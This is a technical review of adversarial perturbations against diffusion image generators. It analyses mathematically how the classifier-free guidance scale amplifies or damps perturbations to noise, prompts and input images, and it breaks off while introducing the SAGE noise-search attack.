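# Adversarial Robustness of Diffusion Image Models and the Effect of the Guidance Scale

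## How diffusion models make images and where they can be perturbed

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time, usually over dozens of steps. In text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion, a text prompt guides the removal, and a number called the guidance scale sets how strongly the prompt influences the result. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which such a system keeps producing acceptable images when someone deliberately alters its inputs, which can include the noise, the prompt, or a picture that a user wants to edit.

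At every sampling step, guidance amplifies the difference between two predictions, and a well-chosen alteration can change that difference. In several settings, it is still unclear whether a higher guidance scale worsens, hides or reduces the resulting damage, because few published experiments vary the scale while holding the attack fixed.

### From noise to image

Training starts at the other end, with clean images and a recipe for spoiling them. The forward process mixes a clean image $z_0$ with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:

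$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step $t$ runs from 0 to the last step $T$, so $z_T$ is almost pure noise. It is the product of all the values of $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$ up to step $t$, where $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise added at step $t$. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (DDPM; Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) uses $T = 1000$ and raises $\beta_t$ from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule, the halfway point, $t = 500$, combines the image scaled by about 0.28 with noise scaled by about 0.96.

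A network called the denoiser, $\varepsilon_\theta$, receives $z_t$ and $t$ and has to predict the noise. Its training loss is the squared error $\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\rVert^2$, averaged over images, steps and noise draws. Once the network has a noise prediction, rearranging the forward formula gives the clean image that the prediction implies:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

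The division matters for robustness because it amplifies errors in the noise prediction. At $t = 500$ on the DDPM schedule, an error shifts the implied clean image by about 3.4 times its own size, and the factor is larger at noisier steps.

To generate, a sampler starts from random $z_T$ and works down to $z_0$. The DDPM sampler removes part of the predicted noise and then adds a little fresh noise $n$ at every step except the last:

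$$z_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(z_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t n$$

Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (DDIM), found a whole family of samplers that work with the same trained network and differ only in $\sigma_t$, the amount of fresh noise. Setting it to zero gives the deterministic rule

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$$

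(The original paper's $\alpha_t$ is the $\bar\alpha_t$ used here.) DDIM can also skip steps, which made it 10 to 50 times faster than DDPM in Song and colleagues' tests. They noticed that the same starting noise gives images with similar high-level features whether the sampler takes few steps or many.

This choice affects how an attack works. Under DDIM, the starting noise, prompt and guidance scale completely determine the image, so a harmful starting noise has the same effect each time it is reused with the same prompt and guidance scale. Under DDPM, the same starting noise leads to different images on different runs, so an attack has to work on average over noise that the attacker may not control.

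### Latents, pixels and edits

Most attacks in the literature target latent diffusion models. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to reduce computation. An encoder compresses the image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent. The diffusion process runs entirely on that grid, and a decoder then turns the result back into pixels in a single pass. With a downsampling factor of 8, a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 latent. A separate text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors, and cross-attention layers inside the denoiser let every part of the latent draw on those vectors at every step.

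Pixel-space models have no encoder and run the same process directly on pixels. They came first but lost ground to latent models for practical reasons. *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that, under identical large-scale pretraining, a latent model learned image structure and agreement with the text substantially faster than a pixel-space model. The gap in quality has narrowed, though. *PixelU* (2026), a pixel-space model that generates images from class labels, beat widely used latent baselines on the standard quality measure and came close to the best latent models. For robustness, the main difference is that pixel-space models lack the encoder, which an attacker can target in a latent model without touching the denoiser.

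Editing an existing picture needs only a small change to the sampling loop. In *SDEdit*, Meng, He and colleagues (2021) added noise to the input picture up to an intermediate level $t_0$ and ran the denoising from there. With little noise the output stays close to the input, flaws included, while with a lot it looks realistic but may have little to do with the input. They proved that the distance between input and output has an upper limit, which grows with the noise, and found that $t_0$ between 0.3 and 0.6 (on a scale where 1 is pure noise) works well for reasonable inputs.

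Software packages call this setting strength, though edit strength is a clearer name. The *Image-to-image* page in the documentation of Diffusers, a widely used open-source library from the company Hugging Face, gives a default of 0.8 and notes that a value of 1 essentially ignores the input. Edit strength determines how much of an attack on the picture survives, because the coefficient $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ fades the picture and any perturbation in it by the same factor. Two edits of the same picture also differ because each starts with its own random draw of noise, even if the sampler used afterwards is deterministic.

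Some newer editors have no edit-strength setting. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) works in a latent space but trains its network to predict a velocity, the direction from noise towards image, and feeds in the input picture as extra tokens alongside the instruction. The picture is therefore a condition, like the prompt, so results about edit strength do not carry over directly.

### The guidance scale

A denoiser that receives a prompt tends to follow it only loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replaced the condition with an empty one at random, so that one network learned to predict noise both with it and without it. At each sampling step the network then runs both ways. Writing $\varepsilon_c$ for the prediction with the prompt and $\varepsilon_u$ for the one with an empty prompt, the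 sampler uses

$$\tilde\varepsilon = \varepsilon_u + w(\varepsilon_c - \varepsilon_u)$$

in place of $\varepsilon_\theta$ in the formulas above. The difference in the brackets is the guidance vector, and $w$ is the guidance scale.

Ho and Salimans wrote the rule as $(1+w)\varepsilon_c - w\varepsilon_u$. This describes the same family of samplers as the displayed formula, but their $w$ is one lower for the same sampler, which makes results tables easy to misread. In this report, $w$ always has the meaning it has in the displayed formula.

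| $w$ | The same setting in Ho and Salimans | Prediction the sampler uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | $\varepsilon_u$: the prompt has no effect |
| 1 | 0 | $\varepsilon_c$: the plain prompt-conditioned prediction |
| 7.5 | 6.5 | $7.5\,\varepsilon_c - 6.5\,\varepsilon_u$: far beyond the conditional prediction |

The default guidance scale for Stable Diffusion in Diffusers is 7.5, and Hugging Face's *Guiders* page, which lists both formulas, gives 1 to 20 as the typical range. The Diffusers image-to-image pipeline applies guidance only when the scale is above 1, so "no guidance" there means $w = 1$, with the prompt still active. In a theoretical paper, the same phrase may well mean $w = 0$.

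*Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives an idealised reading of guidance, in which the guided prediction at each step corresponds to a distribution proportional to $p(z_t)\,p(c \mid z_t)^w$, where $c$ is the prompt and $w$ is the guidance scale. Suppose one candidate image fits the prompt twice as well as another that is equally plausible in itself. It gets twice the other's weight at $w = 1$ and about 180 times the weight at $w = 7.5$, so the images become less diverse. On a toy problem with three overlapping clusters, Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance concentrated each cluster in a small region away from the others. They also warned against taking the formula literally, since the guidance vector of a real network is in general not the gradient of any classifier.

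A multiplier of this kind acts on whatever the guidance vector contains, including any change that an attacker has put there.

### Computing a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model fail. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats to diffusion models, describes such changes as often imperceptible. The perturbation budget $\eta$ limits the size of the change. For images, it is usually a cap on how much each colour value of each pixel can change. With $\eta = 8/255$, no value may change by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

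The usual way to find a harmful change $\delta$ within the budget is projected gradient descent. The attacker picks a loss $L$ that is high when the model does badly and repeats

$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_\eta\big(\delta_k + a\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(x+\delta_k))\big)$$

The gradient tells the attacker which way to nudge each pixel of the picture $x$ to raise the loss. The sign function makes every nudge the same size, $a$, often 1/255 or 2/255. The projection $\Pi_\eta$ then clips any value that has strayed outside the range from $-\eta$ to $\eta$. (The name says descent although this version climbs; an attacker who wants to steer the output towards a chosen target subtracts the step and does descend.)

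For a classifier, the gradient passes through one network once. A diffusion sampler calls its denoiser dozens of times, twice per step with guidance, and computing a gradient through the whole chain takes a lot of memory. Attackers therefore often use a loss that is easier to compute, such as the denoiser's training error at a randomly chosen step. That error normally involves only the prediction with the prompt, so the guidance scale is not used to compute the perturbation and has an effect only when someone later runs the model on the perturbed input.

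Computing gradients also requires access to the network's weights, which Wei and colleagues call the white-box setting. This setting is realistic because many pretrained models are free to download. A black-box attacker sees only finished images, while their gray-box attacker can read the denoiser's output at each step but not its weights.

### Three ways in

The starting noise $z_T$ is the least visible target, because users rarely look at it and many systems derive it from a seed number. An attacker who controls the sampling code can also alter an intermediate $z_t$. A pixel budget means little here, because nobody sees the noise. The relevant limit is on how far the altered noise departs from a typical Gaussian draw, or on the size of the change relative to the noise already present.

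Any user can change the prompt, but text is discrete, so an attacker cannot add a small amount such as 1/255 to a word. The attacker has to swap characters or words, or append a string, and search among the candidates. The budget then limits the number of edits or requires that the meaning stay the same. Attackers with white-box access sometimes perturb the text encoder's vectors instead, which are continuous and allow gradient-based methods, though an ordinary user of a hosted service could not submit such a vector. At the first denoising step, both kinds of perturbation affect only $\varepsilon_c$. After that, the altered latent affects both $\varepsilon_c$ and $\varepsilon_u$.

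Only editing and related uses, such as imitating an artist's style, take an input image. The per-pixel budget suits this input, and the attacker may have good motives, since owners add protective perturbations to their pictures so that diffusion models edit or imitate them badly. In an SDEdit-style edit, the perturbation passes through the encoder and the added noise, then reaches both predictions from the first denoising step onward.

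### What counts as failure

If an attack makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, the classifier is clearly wrong. Damage to a generated image is harder to identify, because millions of images fit a prompt such as "a house by a lake", and an attack that changes one into another does not obviously make the output worse. Researchers therefore use numerical measures, each of which detects a different kind of damage.

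FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images. It passes both through a fixed image-recognition network, summarises each set of features by its mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and computes

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

A higher value means the sets differ more. It doesn't measure the quality of any single image, and it depends heavily on the reference set. The DDPM model of Ho and colleagues, tested on small photographs, scored 3.17 against its training images and 5.24 against held-out ones. Attack papers may use either real photographs or the same model's unattacked outputs as the reference, and scores from one are not comparable with scores from the other.

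The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP is a pair of networks that map images and captions to vectors, trained so that an image and its own caption land close together. The score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, sometimes multiplied by 100. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a CLIP text encoder to read the prompt, so the score is not an independent measure of that model's output. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures the distance between two images' features in several layers of a recognition network, and zero means no difference in those features. Each attacked output therefore needs a reference image, normally the unattacked output from the same random seed.

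These measures can give conflicting results for the same attack. An edit that ignores the user's photograph and generates a new scene from the prompt may have an excellent CLIP score and a terrible LPIPS. Meng and colleagues had already noted, for editing without an attacker, that realism and faithfulness to the input are not positively correlated, because a random realistic photograph is realistic without being faithful to the input. Surveys also define "adversarial attack" differently. Wei and colleagues reserve the term for inputs that produce incorrect results and count unsafe content as a jailbreak, while Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, use it for crafted inputs that make an unmodified model generate sensitive content.

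Raising the guidance scale $w$ also changes clean images, usually making them match the prompt better and vary less. An attacked image at $w = 7.5$ will therefore differ from a clean one at $w = 1$ even if the attack had no effect. A fair comparison uses a clean image made at the same $w$ and from the same seed.

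## How the guidance scale changes the size of a perturbation

Classifier-free guidance is a weighted difference of two predictions, so a few lines of algebra are enough to derive its effect on a perturbation within a single denoising step. A full sampling run is much harder to analyse, and the theory covers simple distributions far better than it covers trained image models.

### One denoising step

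Suppose the latent $z_t$ becomes $z_t+\delta$ while the prompt, the step and the guidance scale stay as they were. If $\delta$ is small, each prediction changes by its derivative times $\delta$. Write $J_u$ for the derivative of $\varepsilon_u$ with respect to the latent and $J_c$ for the derivative of $\varepsilon_c$. Substituting both into the guidance formula gives

$$\Delta\tilde\varepsilon = J_u\delta + w(J_c-J_u)\delta$$

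This is a simple derivation, not an experimental result. The guidance scale multiplies only the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions' responses to the perturbation. If both predictions shift equally, that difference is zero, and the guided prediction at this step shifts by the same amount at $w=15$ as at $w=1$.

The equation is approximate only because it uses derivatives to estimate how the two predictions change. If the actual changes replace $J_u\delta$ and $J_c\delta$, the equation holds exactly for a perturbation of any size. Four runs of the network at one step (clean and perturbed latent, each with and without the prompt) are therefore enough to calculate the response at every guidance scale.

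For the worst case, regroup the right-hand side as $wJ_c\delta-(w-1)J_u\delta$, and suppose that neither derivative can stretch a vector by more than a factor $L$. Then, for $w$ of at least 1,

$$\lVert\Delta\tilde\varepsilon\rVert \le (2w-1)\,L\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

The factor is at most $L$ at $w=1$, $14L$ at $w=7.5$ and $29L$ at $w=15$. Reaching the bound when $w>1$ would require both predictions to change as much as $L$ allows, in exactly opposite directions. That seems unlikely because one network makes both predictions from the same latent, so the actual factor is probably smaller. For $w$ between 0 and 1, the factor is at most $L$ because the guided prediction is a weighted average of the two.

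A perturbed prompt embedding is a simpler case, because it enters $\varepsilon_c$ only. If the embedding changes by $\eta$, and $J_e$ is the derivative of $\varepsilon_c$ with respect to it, then

$$\Delta\tilde\varepsilon = w\,J_e\eta$$

Guidance multiplies the first-order effect by exactly $w$, so the same change to the embedding disturbs the guided prediction 7.5 times as much at $w=7.5$ as at $w=1$. Some users replace the empty prompt with a negative prompt, which lists what the image should not contain. A change to that text affects only $\varepsilon_u$, which guidance multiplies by $-(w-1)$. From the second step onward, the equation for $\delta$ also applies.

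### When guidance damps a perturbation

The table shows two cases for a single coordinate of the prediction, assuming the response without the prompt is $J_u\delta = 0.010$. The prompt raises this response by a fifth in one case and lowers it by a fifth in the other.

| $w$ | Guided response if $J_c\delta = 0.012$ | Guided response if $J_c\delta = 0.008$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0 |
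| 7.5 | 0.025 | −0.005 |
| 9 | 0.028 | −0.008 |
| 15 | 0.040 | −0.020 |

When $J_c\delta = 0.012$, the response roughly doubles between $w=1$ and $w=7.5$ and keeps growing. When $J_c\delta = 0.008$, the response shrinks to zero at $w=5$ and then reverses. It is as large at $w=9$ as at $w=1$, and two and a half times as large at $w=15$. Increasing the guidance scale can therefore damp a perturbation at first, then reverse and enlarge it. In the second case, an experimenter would report an improvement from comparing only $w=1$ with $w=7.5$, but the opposite from comparing $w=1$ with $w=15$.

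A real latent has thousands of coordinates, which need not cancel at the same scale. With $u=J_u\delta$ and $d=(J_c-J_u)\delta$, the squared size of the whole response is

$$\lVert u+wd\rVert^2=\lVert u\rVert^2+2w\,(u\cdot d)+w^2\lVert d\rVert^2$$

This is a parabola in $w$ with its minimum at $w=-(u\cdot d)/\lVert d\rVert^2$. Raising the scale above 1 damps the response only if the minimum lies above 1, and a large enough scale increases the response whenever $d$ isn't zero. Determining which side of the minimum a real attack is on requires measuring both responses.

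### From one step to the finished image

A larger response isn't necessarily a worse one, because the sampler subtracts the noise it predicts. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Golden Classifier-Free Guidance Path via Foresight Fixed Point Iterations*, rearranged the DDIM update so that guidance appears as a separate shift of the latent, by $-w\xi_t$ times the guidance vector, where $\xi_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}-\sqrt{\alpha_t-\bar\alpha_t}$. In the same notation a perturbation passes through a step as

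$$\delta_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(\delta_t-\xi_t\,\Delta\tilde\varepsilon\right)$$

(If the sampler skips steps, $t-1$ stands for the next step it visits and $\alpha_t$ for $\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$.) When $\Delta\tilde\varepsilon$ points the same way as $\delta_t$, the network's noise prediction includes part of the perturbation, and the sampler removes that part. If $\delta$ is positive in the coordinate from the table, the growing response in the middle column means that the sampler removes more of the perturbation, while in the last column, guidance above $w=5$ adds to it.

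Bounds based only on sizes don't account for this. *Editing on the Generative Manifold* (Hu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) derives one for a guided DDIM step, $|a_t|+|b_t|K_t(1+w)$, where $a_t$ and $b_t$ come from the noise schedule and $K_t$ limits the response of each prediction. At $w=7.5$, the factor $1+w$ is 8.5, compared with 14 above. The lower figure also assumes that the guidance vector responds by no more than $K_t$, which doesn't follow from limiting each prediction separately.

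Hu and colleagues also bound a whole run by multiplying the factors for all its steps. On the DDPM schedule, halfway through a 50-step run, $a_t$ is about 1.10 and $b_t$ about −0.11. With $L=1$ and $w=7.5$, the worst-case factor for that step is about 2.6, and fifty such factors multiply to roughly $10^{21}$, a larger change than any image can undergo. The product describes the worst case, in which the perturbation points in the most damaging direction at every step and the sampler never removes any of it.

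An exactly solvable case goes the other way. Ventura, Achilli and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Distortions in High-Dimensional Guided Diffusion Models*, studied a model in which images and prompts are jointly Gaussian. Let the images for one prompt have variance 0.5 in each coordinate, and let the average image vary between prompts with variance 1. Both predictions are then linear, so a change to the starting noise can be followed through a deterministic sampler with pencil and paper. The final displacement, relative to its value at $w=1$, comes out as

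$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.5+1}\right)^{(w-1)/2}$$

At $w=7.5$ that is 0.028, so the finished image moves about 36 times less than it would without extra guidance. Yet near the end of the run, the one-step response to a given $\delta$ is more than five times as large as at $w=1$. Here, all of the extra response pulls the latent back towards the image that the prompt favours. This calculation is also derived, not measured, and Ventura and colleagues themselves analysed a sampler that adds fresh noise.

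Elsewhere, perturbations grow. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) splits the derivative of the sampling flow into a uniform contraction and an amplification along the directions in which realistic images vary. According to *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion* (2025), a perturbation that overlaps with an expanding direction grows exponentially over short stretches of the run. This growth matters most at the boundaries between kinds of image. *Score Shocks* (2026) gives a closed-form growth rate for two equal Gaussian clusters, where nearly identical starting points on opposite sides of the boundary end in different clusters.

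Guidance affects such a boundary only if the prompt distinguishes its two sides. In the two-cluster example, the clusters are at $\pm m$ and each has variance $s$ at the current noise level. At the midpoint, unconditional sampling pushes neighbouring points apart at a rate proportional to $m^2/s^2-1/s$ when this is positive. Guidance towards one cluster changes the rate to $-1/s-(w-1)m^2/s^2$, which pulls neighbouring points together more strongly as $w$ rises. With the prompt "a dog", guidance therefore helps at a boundary between dogs and cats. At a boundary between dogs facing left and dogs facing right, the conditional and unconditional predictions should respond in much the same way, so the scale should make little difference.

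*Guidance Breaks the Fitted Operator* (2026) considers the extreme case of a direction in which images for the prompt vary but images in general do not. Any guidance beyond the plain conditional prediction then makes the flow expand without limit as the noise vanishes, and no sampler can be uniformly stable. This cannot happen with exact predictions, because the images for a prompt are a subset of all images, but a trained network is not guaranteed to avoid it.

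Published stability bounds allow guidance to either increase or decrease the size of a perturbation. *Conditioning Gaussian Processes on Almost Anything* (2026), which covers models of functions, not images, includes the guidance term in its bound on how far apart two sampling paths can move. Guidance with a steep derivative loosens this bound, while contractive guidance can tighten it.

Changing $w$ also moves the whole path, so $J_u$ and $J_c$ at $w=7.5$ differ from those at $w=1$. *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* (2023) compared paths from the same noise seed at scales of 1.0 and 7.5. The path was usually smooth at 1.0, but at 7.5 it oscillated strongly in the early steps with certain higher-order samplers.

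Lower sensitivity could also reduce image quality. In *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026), the models that generated better images also had denoisers with larger leading derivative eigenvalues, meaning that they responded more strongly in their most sensitive directions. Training a denoiser to be more sensitive improved generation further but weakened the benefit of guidance, until the researchers combined their method with random perturbations. They ran no attacks, so the results don't show how sensitivity affects robustness.

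### How guidance distorts the distribution of images

The distribution of finished images does not match the idealised reading of guidance, in which each image's weight is multiplied by its fit to the prompt raised to the power $w$. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved this in *What does guidance do?* for two classes that occupy separate regions. Every point in the target region fits its class perfectly, so reweighting by fit changes nothing, whatever $w$ is. Guided samples nevertheless crowd towards the edge farthest from the other class. This happens because guidance reweights images after noise is added, whereas the idealised reading requires reweighting them before, and the two orders give different distributions.

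In Gaussian models, guidance has a milder effect. It moves the average image for a prompt too far from the overall average and shrinks the variation around it. Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2026) showed in *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance* that both distortions vanish when the data have enough dimensions. This looked reassuring because images have a great many dimensions.

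Ventura and colleagues found that this result depends on the number of classes. With exact predictions and a mixture of Gaussian classes, the distortions vanish in high dimension if the number of classes grows more slowly than exponentially with the dimension, but remain if it grows exponentially. In the jointly Gaussian model, where classes form a continuum, they occur in any dimension. Ventura and colleagues consider the many-class case the realistic one, because a prompt can combine several concepts out of thousands. In their exponential model, as the guidance scale increased, the shift in the average rose to a maximum and then fell, while the variance fell to a minimum and then recovered.

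Their experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 prompts and 20 images per prompt. As the scale rose, the average image features moved further from the class, and images from the same prompt became more alike. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) tested the same model and FLUX-Klein-9B, and found that the collapse was bounded and some diversity remained even at high scales.

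If different starting noises already lead to similar images, a small change to the noise probably makes less visible difference too, which agrees with the Gaussian calculation. But the image they converge on may be distorted. Li and Jiao (2025), in *Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution*, proved that guidance raises quality on average, as measured by classifier probabilities, and pointed out that some individual samples may get worse. A higher $w$ may therefore improve the average score and still make failures worse on particular inputs.

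### When the predictions themselves are wrong

Trained networks also make errors, which guidance combines in the same way as their predictions. Theorists usually write these as errors in the score, the direction in which the probability density of a noisy image rises fastest. The score is obtained by multiplying the noise prediction by $-1/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. If $e_c$ and $e_u$ are the errors with and without the prompt, the guided error is $we_c+(1-w)e_u$. A perturbed prompt embedding acts like an extra error in $e_c$ alone, so this theory applies to it fairly directly.

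Chidambaram and colleagues constructed an example in which, for any nonzero level of score error, a large enough guidance scale $w$ sends samples outside the support of the data. The two classes are uniform on the intervals from 1 to 2 and from −2 to −1. Where the wrong class dominates, the guided score is about $2w-1$ times the plain conditional score, and the latent overshoots the target interval before returning. They kept the scores exact up to a certain distance and made them wrong beyond it, where data are so rare that the average error stays tiny. A latent that reaches this region stops moving and does not return to the interval.

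The mechanism is plausible for real models, but the threshold in the proof is far too large to matter in practice. The latent freezes at $\ln(w)/32$, which is past the interval's end at 2 only if $w$ exceeds $e^{64}$, about $6\times10^{27}$. The paper's experiments are more informative about ordinary settings. On a two-dimensional toy problem and on handwritten digits, a scale of 4 in the convention used here gave the best-looking samples, and larger scales produced the overshoot and return that the theory predicts.

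Luo, Yao and Li (2026), in *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models*, identified errors that are harmless until guidance is used. For example, an error might make points circulate along lines of equal density. As many points arrive at each place as leave it, so the distribution stays the same. Guided sampling produces a distribution with different lines of equal density, so the same circulation carries points across those lines, from one part of the distribution to another.

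They tested this on five Gaussian classes in 20 dimensions, adding both harmless circulation and ordinary errors to exact scores. At each guidance scale, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, between the resulting distribution and the one from error-free sampling at the same scale.

| $w$ | Divergence from ordinary errors | Divergence from errors that guidance activates | Total |
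|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.97 | 0 | 2.97 |
| 3 | 3.09 | 0.06 | 3.15 |
| 5 | 3.03 | 0.43 | 3.45 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 7.83 | 10.57 |
| 12 | 2.48 | 19.36 | 21.84 |

The total barely changes until $w=5$, then increases more than sixfold by $w=12$. A second set of experiments with skewed (gamma) distributions gave nearly the same numbers. These errors were not chosen to do damage, and the experiments used no trained network, so the sharp increase may start at quite a different scale in an image model. Luo and colleagues also note that, under their equations, the activated error need not grow steadily with the scale, since its parts can cancel.

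Their evidence from images is visual. They took networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, and fitted a filter meant to remove the circulating part of the error. At $w=1$, the filtered and original networks produced nearly identical pictures. At $w=7.5$ and $w=10$, the original networks' pictures were badly distorted and oversaturated, while most of the filtered networks' pictures kept recognisable outlines. The authors acknowledge that the filter may also have altered other errors, so the comparison supports their explanation but does not show that the circulating part alone caused the distortion.

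### Where the formula stops applying

Some fast models don't combine two predictions. In guidance distillation, a student network takes $w$ as an input and learns to reproduce in one pass the guided output that a teacher computes in two. Its response to a perturbed latent is $J(w)\delta$, where $J(w)$ is a single derivative whose dependence on $w$ is determined by training.

A student that copied its teacher perfectly at every latent would have the same derivative, and the formula would still hold. Training only makes their outputs close, and only at the kinds of latents that occur in training. Functions with close outputs can have very different slopes. For example, adding $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by as much as 1. An attacker who follows gradients looks for steep slopes, so neither the $(2w-1)L$ bound nor the factor $w$ for prompt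 changes carries over automatically. The attacker also has to choose a value of $w$ to compute a gradient.

A scale that varies by step is easier to handle, because the formula holds at each step with that step's $w_t$. However, no single number describes the whole run, and the order of the values matters because each step acts on the output of earlier steps. Ventura and colleagues, for example, proposed starting with a high scale and ending with what they call negative guidance. Their $w$ is one lower than the one used here, so their negative guidance corresponds to a scale between 0 and 1 in this report. In that range, the guided prediction is a weighted average, and a step can't amplify the response beyond $L$. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, spending 50 to 70% of the steps in that range made the images more diverse while keeping good separation between classes. Ventura and colleagues didn't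 test perturbed inputs.

Other methods set the scale from the current latent, which adds a term to the derivative:

$$\Delta\tilde\varepsilon = J_u\delta+w(J_c-J_u)\delta+(\nabla w\cdot\delta)(\varepsilon_c-\varepsilon_u)$$

Under such a rule, a perturbation that shifts both predictions equally can still change the result by changing the scale. Corrected guidance rules that clip or project the guidance vector each need a separate derivative calculation.

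## Perturbing the sampling noise and the prompt

Papers on attacking the noise and the prompt mostly compare finished images instead of measuring the two predictions separately, and several don't report the guidance scale. Their results still show which attacks work, and sometimes suggest how a higher scale would affect those attacks.

### Steering a half-finished image towards another class

*Exploring Adversarial Perturbations to Diffusion Models*, a small study by Saidi and Zhou at Columbia University, is the closest direct comparison of guided and unguided models. They used three DDPM models: one without labels, one that takes a class label as input, and one that uses the label through classifier-free guidance. Sampling took 300 steps, counted down from the start of the run. They interrupted it at $t = 50$, 100, 150 or 200, added a perturbation to the partly denoised image $x_t$, and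 let the sampler continue. An attack at $t = 200$ therefore comes a third of the way through the run, and one at $t = 50$ comes with a sixth of the run left.

They tried Gaussian noise and two gradient attacks. For the gradient attacks, they completed the run from $x_t$ with the correct label, giving $x_0$, and with a wrong label, giving a target image $x_{\text{adv}}$. They then changed the half-finished image by

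$$\delta = -\nabla_{x_t}\lVert x_0 - x_{\text{adv}}\rVert^2$$

One version of the attack took a single step in the direction that moves the finished image toward the target fastest, and the other took several such steps.

| Perturbation | Class-conditional model | Guided model |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Same kind of image, with some texture changes from late perturbations | Much the same |
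| One gradient step | Clear artefacts, but little resemblance to the target | No noticeable effect, especially from early perturbations |
| Several gradient steps | Late perturbations move the image towards the target | Late perturbations move the image towards the target |

The models differ only in the middle row, where the attack damaged the class-conditional model's images. It did not turn either model's images into the intended target.

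Saidi and Zhou's comparison is weak evidence about the effect of guidance. They judged the results from example pictures, with no success rates or distance measures, and did not vary the guidance scale or state its value. They also trained the guided network differently, sometimes removing the label, so the comparison changes both the network and the sampling rule. Running the guided network at $w=1$ and at several higher values would have isolated the effect of guidance.

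The attacks on the two models may also have differed in strength. Let $J$ be the derivative of the finished image with respect to $x_t$. The gradient step is then $-2J^\top(x_0-x_{\text{adv}})$, and to first order it moves the finished image by $-2JJ^\top(x_0-x_{\text{adv}})$. If guidance halves $J$, then for the same gap between image and target, one step perturbs $x_t$ half as much and moves the finished image a quarter as far. The attack as written has no budget or rescaling to correct for this, so the guided model may look more robust partly because its attack was weaker. Taking more steps would make up the difference, which fits the last row of the table.

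### Why guidance might absorb the perturbation

Saidi and Zhou attribute the result to the unconditional score. They argue that this score covers every class, so a push towards another class does not conflict with it, and that guided sampling uses a weighted combination of the unconditional and conditional scores. Their description of the unconditional score is reasonable, but their conclusion doesn't follow, because guidance gives that score a negative weight (−6.5 at $w=7.5$). If the unconditional prediction favours the wrong class, guidance pushes the sample away from that class.

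The earlier example of two clusters at $\pm m$, each with variance $s$, separates the two contributions when the clusters are far apart. If the label specifies the cluster at $+m$ but an attacker has moved the latent to $-m$, the unconditional score is almost zero because the latent is at the centre of a cluster. The conditional score is $2m/s$, so the guided score is about $2wm/s$. The unconditional score leaves the perturbation uncorrected, as Saidi and Zhou argue, but the conditional score pushes the latent back towards $+m$, and guidance multiplies that push by $w$.

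A better explanation is that guidance pulls the sample back to its intended class. This is consistent with *AdvDiff* (2023), which uses diffusion models to generate adversarial images for classifiers and derives guidance from the gradient of an implicit classifier. A latent pushed towards the wrong class gets a low score for the intended class from that classifier, and guidance moves the latent in the direction that raises the score.

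The pull towards the class would also explain why the timing of the attack matters. The sampler has 200 steps left to correct the image after an attack at $t=200$, but only 50 after an attack at $t=50$. The pull should protect less against changes that leave the class intact, such as a different texture or pose, as with the dogs facing left and right. The pictures are not enough to distinguish this explanation from a weaker attack. Giving both models perturbations of equal size, and recording $\varepsilon_c$ and $\varepsilon_u$ before and after, would distinguish the two.

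### Searching for harmful starting noise

An attacker who controls only the starting noise has a harder problem, because the gradient must pass through the whole sampling run. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) introduces SAGE, a system that attacks the starting noise this way. SAGE also searches for harmful token embeddings and for ordinary prompts that produce wrong images.

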